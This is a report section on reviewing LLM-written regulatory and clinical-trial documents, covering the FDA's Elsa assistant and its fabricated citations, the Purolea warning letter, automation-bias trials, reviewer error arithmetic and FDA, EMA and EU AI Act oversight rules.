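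### Elsa, the FDA's internal assistant

The FDA reviews protocols and results from many companies, and since June 2025 its staff have had an LLM assistant called Elsa, which they use to read, write and summarise documents. *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) quotes early opinions from employees, some of whom found Elsa accurate while others said it could give wrong answers.

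In July 2025, CNN reported more serious problems after speaking to six current and former FDA employees. According to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*, three had found Elsa helpful for tasks such as meeting notes and summaries, while three said it made up studies. It also misrepresented real research. One employee said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025).

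NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* separately reports that an FDA reviewer had stopped using Elsa to draft letters to drug companies that cited FDA guidance, because the tool invented guidance documents. One apparent quotation was so believable that colleagues searched the FDA's network for the document.

Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, said he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff did not have to use Elsa. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told Engadget that CNN had taken information out of context and relied on disgruntled former employees and on people who had never used the current version. The department accepted in its reply to NOTUS that LLMs fabricate, and said the FDA had added guardrails, disclaimers and training.

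Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's chief AI officer, had made a stronger claim in June. RAPS's *FDA* (2025), a news report from a society of regulatory professionals, quotes him as saying that Elsa could hallucinate in ordinary use but cannot when it has to cite documents from a chosen library. But citations do not guarantee accuracy. In BCG's retrieval study, GPT-4 lost about a fifth of the marks for references even when it had the documents.

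The staff accounts also cover only the fabrications that someone noticed. They show that FDA reviewers catch some errors and spend time doing so, but not how many errors the reviewers miss.

In December 2025, FDA cited internal data showing that more than 70% of its staff used Elsa voluntarily. By April 2026, more than 80% of staff used generative AI, up from about 1% in early 2025, according to Walsh's figures in The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials*. The 80% figure covers generative AI in general, so it may include staff who use tools other than Elsa.

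In *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, Athni (2026) reports that the FDA switched Elsa's underlying model from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini and released Elsa 4.0 in May 2026. Staff used to give Elsa documents by hand, but the agency is now connecting it to its main data systems. The current version can find many more real documents, so the complaints from 2025 may not apply to it. But Athni warns that a mistake in retrieving or combining data could now spread through a whole review.

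FDA said when it announced Elsa 4.0 that human experts verify all inputs, analytic processes and outputs. It did not give an error rate or explain how the experts do this verification. No independent test of Elsa's accuracy appears to be public.

The FDA may also lack enough people to do the checking. About 3,500 of its employees lost their jobs in April 2025, though it began rehiring some in May. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reports that the agency was still short-staffed in November 2026. Athni adds that reviewers who rely on AI summaries may gradually lose the skill to judge the original evidence.

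Makary and Walsh have both since left. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported in July that it was unclear who governed the agency's AI work. By November the FDA had two councils to oversee it, and staff could use AI in an "assistive capacity" in reviews and inspections, according to National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026). (Under an executive order from September, FDA (2026) now uses the term "super intelligence" for AI.)

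One of the FDA's pilots could provide better evidence. Citizen Portal's *FDA outlines AI governance*, an unofficial meeting summary, describes cancer reviewers who run AI alongside a traditional review and test its prompts against past reviews. If the traditional reviewers don't see the AI's answer, the FDA could count the errors and omissions in each review.

### What a second reviewer adds

Walsh also argued that an error was unlikely to leave the FDA because so many people review its work. Extra reviewers help, but less so if they miss the same errors.

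Suppose a draft contains ten errors and a reviewer catches 70% of them, leaving three on average. If a second reviewer also catches 70%, and the two miss errors independently, an average of 10 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.9 errors remain. The chance that at least one remains is still about 61%.

Now suppose that two of the ten errors are omissions that neither reviewer would notice, and that each reviewer catches seven-eighths of the other eight. Each still catches seven of the ten errors. After both reviews, the two omissions and an average of 0.1 of the other errors remain, or 2.1 in total.

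| Who reviews the draft | Errors left on average | Chance that none remain |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer who catches 70% | 3.0 | 3% |
| Two such reviewers, independent of each other | 0.9 | 39% |
| Two such reviewers who both miss the same two omissions | 2.1 | 0% |
| One of those two, plus someone who catches half of every kind of error | 1.5 | 15% |

The last row has a better result than the row above it, even though its second reviewer is weaker, because she does not share the first reviewer's blind spot. Two medical writers with the same training may therefore be less useful than one writer and a nurse from a trial site. Reviewers should also work separately. If the second reviewer knows that the first has approved the draft, she may look less closely, and her misses will no longer be independent of the first reviewer's.

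### Remedies and the evidence for them

Training is the most common remedy, but physicians in the Pakistani trial still accepted bad advice after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so training may still have reduced the problem. Explanations from the AI system appear to help little. In the study that McKnight's Senior Living reported, clinicians lost 11 points when they used a biased model. Explanations recovered only about two of those points, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

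The mechanism suggests that reading the source before the draft should reduce the draft's influence, but neither the 2025 trial nor its 2026 successor compared the two orders of reading. Reading a whole protocol first could also take as much time as the model saved. A reasonable compromise for the arthritis consent form would be to read the side-effect table and list the risks patients need to know before opening the draft, then compare the draft with that list.

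A company can also check high-risk facts separately from the general review. For the consent form, these might be the dose, the visits, the serious risks and the emergency contact. If two of the ten errors concern such facts, a general review that catches 70% would leave 0.6 of them on average, while a separate check that catches 95% would leave 0.1. The 95% is an assumption. The nearest evidence in these cases, InformGen's test with corrected tables, did not isolate the effect of the human check.

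A company can measure detection directly by planting known errors in a copy of a draft, as the researchers did with the physicians, and asking a reviewer who doesn't know where they are to find them. If she finds 14 of 20, her estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%. If she finds 70 of 100, the estimate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 60% to 78%.

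The result can also be used to estimate how many real errors the reviewer missed. If the same reviewer finds 14 real errors at a 70% detection rate, the draft probably had about 20, so about six remain. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones, so the planted errors should include omissions. Staff also need a reliable record of the planted errors so that none reaches a patient. The diagnostic trials did not test whether the exercise makes reviewers more alert.

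*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which other models were used to check a model's recommendations. In the trial, 72 physicians trained in AI evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a 2025 model. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw a note on ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating, averaged from three LLMs of different families and shown with a coloured traffic light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

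This is encouraging, although the trial does not show how much of the gain came from the traffic light and how much from the note. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the checking models to catch, because people had inserted them. A mistake that an LLM makes itself, perhaps because a protocol is ambiguous, is more likely to be missed by other LLMs. A green light beside such a mistake could make the reviewer less careful.

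For document review, a sponsor could give the source documents to a checking model from a different supplier, but the model would still miss facts that are not in them.

### When a person and a model do better together

Reviewers can also reject correct advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those with access to an LLM had a median score of 76% and those with only conventional resources had a median of 74%. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group, so the physicians who had access to it must often have failed to benefit from its better answers.

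Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject have found that people distrust algorithms, and that this distrust is strongest among highly trained experts. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. Other research it covers found that adding a person made the results worse where AI alone did better than people, but that combining the two improved results in other cases.

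A person and a model together can catch more errors than either alone if they find different errors and the person takes the model's warnings seriously. Suppose a medical writer catches an average of seven errors in ten and a checking model catches eight, independently of each other. Alone, the writer would miss three and the model two. If the writer reads the draft herself and then accepts every correct warning, together they miss an average of 0.6 errors. If she wrongly dismisses a quarter of the correct warnings about errors she had missed, they miss 1.2, still fewer than either alone. If she dismisses more than about 58% of those warnings, the pair does worse than the model alone.

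False alarms make such dismissals more likely and take up time, so the company should count them too. In the arthritis report, the model might be better at finding every outdated figure, and the physician at questioning why a patient left the trial. To find out whether this division of work helps, the company could compare the errors left in the same drafts by the writer alone, the model alone and the two together. This would follow the regulators' principle that the performance of the human and the AI as a team matters.

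## What regulators require: the Purolea warning letter and the rules for trials

The FDA's most direct statement on reviewing AI-written documents comes from a case about drug manufacturing, not drug testing. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is an FDA warning letter to a maker of homeopathic products in Livonia, Michigan. A warning letter is a formal notice of violations, not a court judgment, but a company that ignores one risks legal action, including seizure of its products. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), this was the first time the FDA had cited a drug manufacturer for relying improperly on AI to meet manufacturing rules.

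### What the FDA found at Purolea

FDA investigators inspected the factory in October 2025. Purolea told them it used AI agents to help comply with FDA regulations. The agents had written its procedures, its product specifications (limits for qualities such as strength and purity) and its master production or control records (the instructions for making each batch). The FDA concluded that Purolea had failed to review these documents to ensure they were accurate and met the regulations.

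The rule the FDA cited, 21 CFR 211.22(c), does not mention AI. It makes a manufacturer's quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity.

Purolea had also sold products without process validation, which a separate regulation, 21 CFR 211.100, requires. Process validation is evidence that a manufacturing process reliably makes a product that meets its specification. For a cream, this might include samples from the top, middle and bottom of the tank showing that the active ingredient has spread evenly. According to the FDA's letter, the company said it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent never mentioned it.

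The agent's error was therefore an omission. Even if every sentence in its procedures was correct, a reviewer who checked them one by one would not have found the missing step. Only a reviewer who knew the regulations could have noticed it, so a signature from someone who knew no more than the owner would not have helped.

Purolea had stopped production by the time the FDA sent its warning letter. If the company resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". The FDA also advised Purolea to hire a qualified consultant to audit the whole operation. Some of Purolea's products were still on the market, so the FDA asked how the company would verify that they met their specifications.

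### Whether AI was the cause

Only three paragraphs of the letter discuss AI. The rest describes a factory with insects, filth and leaves inside, and a loading door that opened directly from the manufacturing area to the outdoors. Purolea released products without testing them for harmful microbes. It relied on its suppliers' test certificates without establishing that they were reliable, and did not adequately test ingredients at risk of a contaminant that has caused fatal poisonings. Its quality unit did not make sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. Purolea also sold unapproved products labelled for shingles and genital herpes.

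In *What the Purolea Warning Letter Really Means for AI in Medtech*, Nichols (2026) argues that AI was not the root cause. He says Purolea had no functioning quality unit, so nobody could review a draft or turn it into an approved record, and a better AI system would have produced the same outcome. Nichols works for Greenlight Guru, which sells quality-management software to medical device companies, and his article ends by promoting that software. But the letter supports his main point. The company would have needed a working quality unit even if a consultant had written its procedures.

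AI may still have made matters worse. Someone who doesn't know the regulations will struggle to write a specification from scratch, which is a reason to hire an expert. An AI agent removes that difficulty by producing a professional-looking specification in minutes, but it doesn't supply an expert's knowledge of the regulations.

The letter does not show whether this happened at Purolea. It contains none of the prompts or answers, and the FDA has blacked out what may be the agent's name. An agent might well have listed process validation if asked what the company must do before selling a cream, but not if asked only for a mixing procedure.

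### How much review "any output" requires

The words "any output" have attracted more debate than the rest of the letter. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, calls the sentence containing them the FDA's most consequential statement in the case. It also quotes Michael Davis, acting director of the FDA's drug centre, as saying that an expert from the quality unit must review and authorise any output "before it can be acted upon".

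The article discusses how much review this takes. A company that could review less as its tool proved more reliable would have a reason to invest in better tools, but always giving every document the same full review would use up much of the time saved. Until the FDA clarifies the standard, quality staff have little reason to review less, because they could be held responsible for violations.

The letter establishes that a person must approve each document. Section 211.22(c) already required this for specifications and procedures, whoever writes them. A company cannot approve one document in ten and release the rest, however good its tool is. But neither the rule nor the letter specifies how long a reviewer must spend or whether they must check every sentence against a source.

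"Any output" probably has limits too. It likely means output that affects how the company makes or checks its drugs, and not, for example, an email about parking that an employee asks an agent to shorten. The FDA was discussing help with activities such as developing procedures and specifications.

One argument for keeping review equally thorough is that a tool's average reliability does not show which document is wrong. An error in a master production record can also affect every batch made from it. Reliability also takes a lot of evidence to establish. If reviewers find no errors in 60 documents, the tool could still be making errors in about 5% of the documents it writes, because a tool with that error rate would produce 60 documents in a row without an error about one time in 20. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 documents without an error. A small manufacturer may never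 write that many, and a new version of the model would restart the count.

The best argument against equal review is that reviewers have limited time. Suppose a quality unit has 100 hours to approve 200 documents, or 30 minutes for each. If 20 of them are specifications or production records in which a mistake could injure someone, the unit could spend two hours on each of those and 20 minutes on each of the other 180, and a person would still approve every document.

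That plan bases the level of review on the harm an error could do, which is easier to defend than basing it on the tool's reliability alone. If reviewers read a better model's drafts less closely, some of the benefit of using that model is lost. That loss is more acceptable if the missed errors are in training timetables than if they are in limits on a toxic impurity.

The FDA has considered lighter review for another kind of product, medical devices that use generative AI. According to the law firm Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), the agency's device centre published a discussion paper in August. The centre asked whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, including clinicians' review of samples of the device's output. The paper is only a request for comments and does not change the manufacturing rules, but it shows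 that the FDA is willing to consider forms of oversight other than full review of every output.

### What carries over to clinical trials

The rule the FDA cited at Purolea covers drug manufacturing. It could apply to the arthritis trial if the sponsor used an LLM to write the specification for tablets it was making for a late-phase trial, and the quality unit did not review the specification. The FDA could not cite it over an unreviewed protocol, consent form or lay summary. Separate regulations govern consent, ethics committees and trials of unapproved drugs, and E6(R3) makes the sponsor responsible for the trial.

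The FDA's reasoning applies to clinical trials more easily than the rule itself does. The agency applied existing duties to a new tool and did not accept the excuse that the tool had not mentioned a requirement. If the arthritis consent form left out a known liver risk, a sponsor that blamed its LLM would have no better excuse than Purolea did. DLA Piper also thinks the same compliance risks exist in other regulated work, and advises companies to find out where they use AI and how they review its output.

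The Purolea letter's demand that an authorised person clear any AI output does not automatically apply to clinical trials. If it did, it would change little for consent forms, because an ethics committee already has to approve them. It would matter much more for agents that file or update thousands of trial records, because people now mostly check only samples and exceptions. Having a person clear each change separately could remove the reason for using an agent.

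The FDA may issue more specific guidance. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that in July the agency's drug centre added a document on assurance for AI-based software to its plans for the year. The document would cover both drug manufacturing and clinical investigations, but the centre does not have to publish everything it plans.

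### The FDA's draft guidance on AI that produces evidence

The FDA already has a proposed method for some uses of AI in trials. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft from January of that year, concerns AI that produces information or data to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It has seven steps:

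1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's role and scope in answering it.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model's output is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

Model risk combines two factors that the company rates separately. Model influence is how much the model's output counts compared with other evidence, and decision consequence is how serious the result of a wrong decision would be. The amount of testing, documentation and oversight should match the model risk. The FDA may ask for very little information about a low-risk model.

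The FDA illustrates this with a trial of an imaginary Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants an AI model to use participants' characteristics and laboratory results to identify those at low risk, who could go home. No other evidence would affect that decision, so the model's influence is high. A wrong decision could leave someone at home without treatment during a reaction, so the consequence is also high. Together, these make the model risk high.

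In a second example, an AI system uses photographs to check whether vials contain the right volume of a drug. The wrong volume could cause medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But staff also measure a sample of vials from every batch, which makes the model's influence low and the overall risk medium.

The FDA's examples stop at step 3, but the Drug A example might continue as follows. In step 4, the sponsor plans to test the model on people from a different trial, whose data it did not use to develop the model. Suppose 20 of them had the reaction and the model classified 19, or 95%, as high risk. The 95% confidence interval would be about 76% to 99%. If 16 people in the new trial were going to have the reaction, relying on the model would mean sending home about one of them at the 95% rate and about four at the 76% rate. The FDA asks for confidence intervals with all such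 results, and this one is a good reason not to let the model decide alone.

The sponsor could respond in step 7 by testing the model further, adding safety controls, using other evidence alongside the model, changing the modelling approach or abandoning the proposed use. For example, a physician could examine everyone the model classifies as low risk, but this would reduce the model's influence only if the physician sometimes disagreed with it. When a human is in the loop, the FDA therefore recommends evaluating the human and the AI as a team instead of testing the model in isolation. The experiments on automation bias strongly support this recommendation.

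The method suits a commercial LLM less well than a model the sponsor built itself. In step 4, the FDA asks, where applicable, what data the developer used to train the model. A sponsor using a commercial LLM usually cannot answer, because suppliers disclose little about their training data. It may also be unable to show that the training data excluded the documents used to test the LLM, especially if those were published trial reports. New, unpublished documents from the sponsor's own files would make a better test.

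### What the exclusion for drafting covers

The FDA excludes AI that a company uses for "operational efficiencies", and gives drafting a regulatory submission as an example. But the exclusion applies only if the use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results.

In the arthritis trial, whether the draft guidance applies depends on how the physician uses the LLM. It applies if the LLM recommends a dose from the results of earlier trials, because the LLM is then producing information that supports a decision about safety and effectiveness. It does not apply if the physician has already chosen the dose and the LLM is only drafting the text.

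It is harder to tell whether the exclusion applies to drafting the schedule of assessments. An LLM that copies the physician's list of tests into a table is doing clerical work, but leaving out the liver test at week 8 could hurt a participant. On the natural reading, the exclusion does not apply to this kind of drafting because it can affect safety. A sponsor that relies on reviewers to catch such mistakes ought to measure how accurately they do so. The FDA encourages sponsors to ask early if they are unsure whether their use is covered.

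The FDA issued this guidance as a draft, and no final version appears to be public. Like the FDA's other guidance, a final version would not be legally binding. According to Bilodeau, acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas has said that AI remains a top priority for the agency.

### The EMA-FDA principles

In January 2026, the EMA and the FDA agreed on ten shorter and more general principles. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) covers topics including data records, model design and the need for experts in both AI and medicine. Principles 2, 4 and 8 are the most relevant to human oversight.

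Principle 4 calls for a well-defined context of use. Under principle 2, validation and oversight should be proportionate to that context and to the model risk. Under principle 8, companies should assess the complete system, including how people interact with the AI.

Suppose participants in the arthritis trial keep diaries, and an LLM marks entries that seem to describe a flare. A rheumatologist then reads each marked entry and confirms or rejects it. That arrangement is the context of use. If the sponsor later wanted the LLM to look for side effects in the same diaries, it would need to define and test a new context of use. Because the trial's main result depends on the number of flares, principle 2 would call for much more testing of the LLM that marks flares than of software that only sorts the diaries by date.

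To see why principle 8 matters, suppose the diaries contain 100 real flares. The LLM marks 90 of them and also marks 30 entries that are not flares. The rheumatologist confirms 85 of the real ones and rejects 25 of the false ones.

| | Real flares counted | False flares counted |
|---|---|---|
| LLM alone | 90 | 30 |
| LLM and rheumatologist | 85 | 5 |

The rheumatologist removes most of the false flares but also five real ones. She cannot recover the ten that the LLM missed, because she never sees those entries. A test of the LLM alone would not show her corrections or her mistakes. The sponsor could find some of the missed flares by having her also read a sample of unmarked entries.

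The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026) explains that the principles are not legally binding and that the EMA will develop further guidance from them. Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026) overstates their force by saying that the principles on data and model design set "mandatory prerequisites". The same article usefully describes the reviewer as a qualified person who can independently assess whether AI output is accurate and complete. Checking for completeness is important because Purolea's problem was a missing requirement.

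The two agencies' preference for proportionate oversight supports companies that want to vary the amount of review. But it does not override a rule, such as the manufacturing rule, that requires approval of every document.

### Where consent forms and medical communications fall

The EMA and the FDA limit their principles to AI that generates or analyses evidence. Consent forms mainly explain existing evidence, and lay summaries and advertisements present it, so an LLM that only drafts these documents is probably outside the principles. The FDA also excludes the protection of human subjects from the scope of its draft guidance, but advises companies to consider it.

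For the arthritis sponsor, the position is roughly as follows.

| What the LLM does | FDA draft guidance | EMA-FDA principles | Existing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a dose from earlier results | Applies | Apply | Regulator and ethics committee review the protocol |
| Finds flares in patients' diaries | Applies | Apply | Sponsor is responsible for the data |
| Writes up a protocol from decisions staff have made | Excluded, unless it affects safety or results | Probably do not apply | Regulator and ethics committee review the protocol |
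| Drafts a consent form | Probably does not apply | Probably do not apply | Ethics committee approves the form |
| Drafts a lay summary | Probably does not apply | Probably do not apply | Sponsor is responsible for the summary |
| Drafts an advertisement or a reply to a doctor | Probably does not apply | Probably do not apply | Company review and promotional rules |

These documents are still covered by rules, and people are still responsible for them, but there is no agreed way to test the LLM that drafts them. An ethics committee can reject a bad consent form, but neither the draft guidance nor the principles include an expected error rate for the sponsor's drafting tool or a way to determine it.

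A sponsor could use the FDA's method voluntarily. For a consent form, the question might be which risks a participant needs to know about. The context of use might be that the LLM drafts the risk section from the protocol, and a physician compares it with the full list of side effects. Omitting a liver risk could do serious harm, so the sponsor would test the LLM and the physician together on many past trials. Directions to the hospital car park would need only a quick check. The method would require the sponsor to say who decides which risks are serious enough to include, but would not provide criteria for that decision.

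In October 2026, the FDA issued final guidance on apps and other software that drug companies provide for use with their prescription drugs already on the market. According to the law firm Akin's *FDA Finalizes Guidance On Prescription Drug Use-Related Software* (2026), the FDA treats any content that such software shows to a patient, caregiver or health professional as drug labelling. Pollard, Mikson and colleagues (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance On Prescription Drug Use-Related Software*, add that most content from standalone apps counts as promotional labelling.

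If the arthritis tablet were on sale and its maker offered patients an LLM-based app to answer questions about it, the app's answers would therefore probably be promotional labelling. As with emails to doctors, the company could avoid having to review each new wording by having the app choose from approved answers.

The EMA has addressed LLMs more directly than the joint principles do. Its 2024 reflection paper on AI calls for close human supervision when companies use AI to draft, edit or translate product information, the official text about a medicine for doctors and patients. Because LLMs can produce plausible text that is wrong or incomplete, the EMA wants companies to check all of the text before they submit it. This is close to the FDA's "any output", but it applies to product information and does not specifically cover consent forms or advertisements, although LLMs would be prone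 to the same errors there.

In 2024, the EMA and Europe's national medicines agencies also published principles for their own staff on using LLMs. The principles advise staff to take care over what information they enter, think critically about the output and cross-check it. They do not apply to sponsors.

### Whether the EU's AI Act requires human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, explicitly requires human oversight, but only for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop them when necessary. This describes effective oversight better than a requirement for a signature does.

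High-risk systems include AI in certain regulated products, such as some medical devices, and AI for listed purposes such as hiring workers, assessing credit and policing. The list does not include drafting a trial protocol, a consent form or an answer to a doctor. Simmons & Simmons conclude that most uses of AI in developing and selling medicines will fall outside the high-risk requirements. Article 14 therefore probably does not apply to the writing tasks in the arthritis trial.

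A sponsor would still need to check the classification of each system in a trial separately. Software that reads participants' blood tests and adjusts their doses might be a medical device, for example, even if the LLM that drafts their consent form is not. Simmons & Simmons note that medical devices may also end up outside the Act's high-risk requirements.

The disclosure duty in Article 50, which may apply to an unreviewed lay summary, does not depend on whether a system is high-risk.

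### The proposed FDA pilot for early trials

The FDA has also proposed a pilot programme that could provide evidence about AI in trials, and asked for comments on it in an April notice, *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026). Hall Render's *FDA Issues RFI on AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026) explains that the pilot would cover phase 1 and early phase 2 trials. AI might help to select patients, choose doses, monitor safety and decide sooner whether to continue developing a drug.

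According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government, the FDA asked how it should evaluate the pilot. Possible measures include speed, decision quality, participant safety, the AI systems' performance and comparisons.

The FDA extended the comment period in May. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that companies and academics wanted clearer objectives and a governance structure with specific measures and goals. The FDA does not appear to have launched the AI pilot. In September, it opened applications for a different program, the Expedited IND Pilot (FDA, 2026), which is not designed to test AI but pairs drug companies with research institutions to start the first human trials of new drugs sooner.

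If the AI pilot goes ahead, speed will be much easier to measure than the quality of decisions. Suppose AI advises a sponsor to abandon a drug after 20 patients instead of 60. The time saved is obvious, but if the drug would have worked, probably nobody will find out, because it won't be tested again. A useful comparison would have one team decide with AI and another without it, then continue some trials that only the AI-assisted team wanted to stop, if that was safe for the patients.
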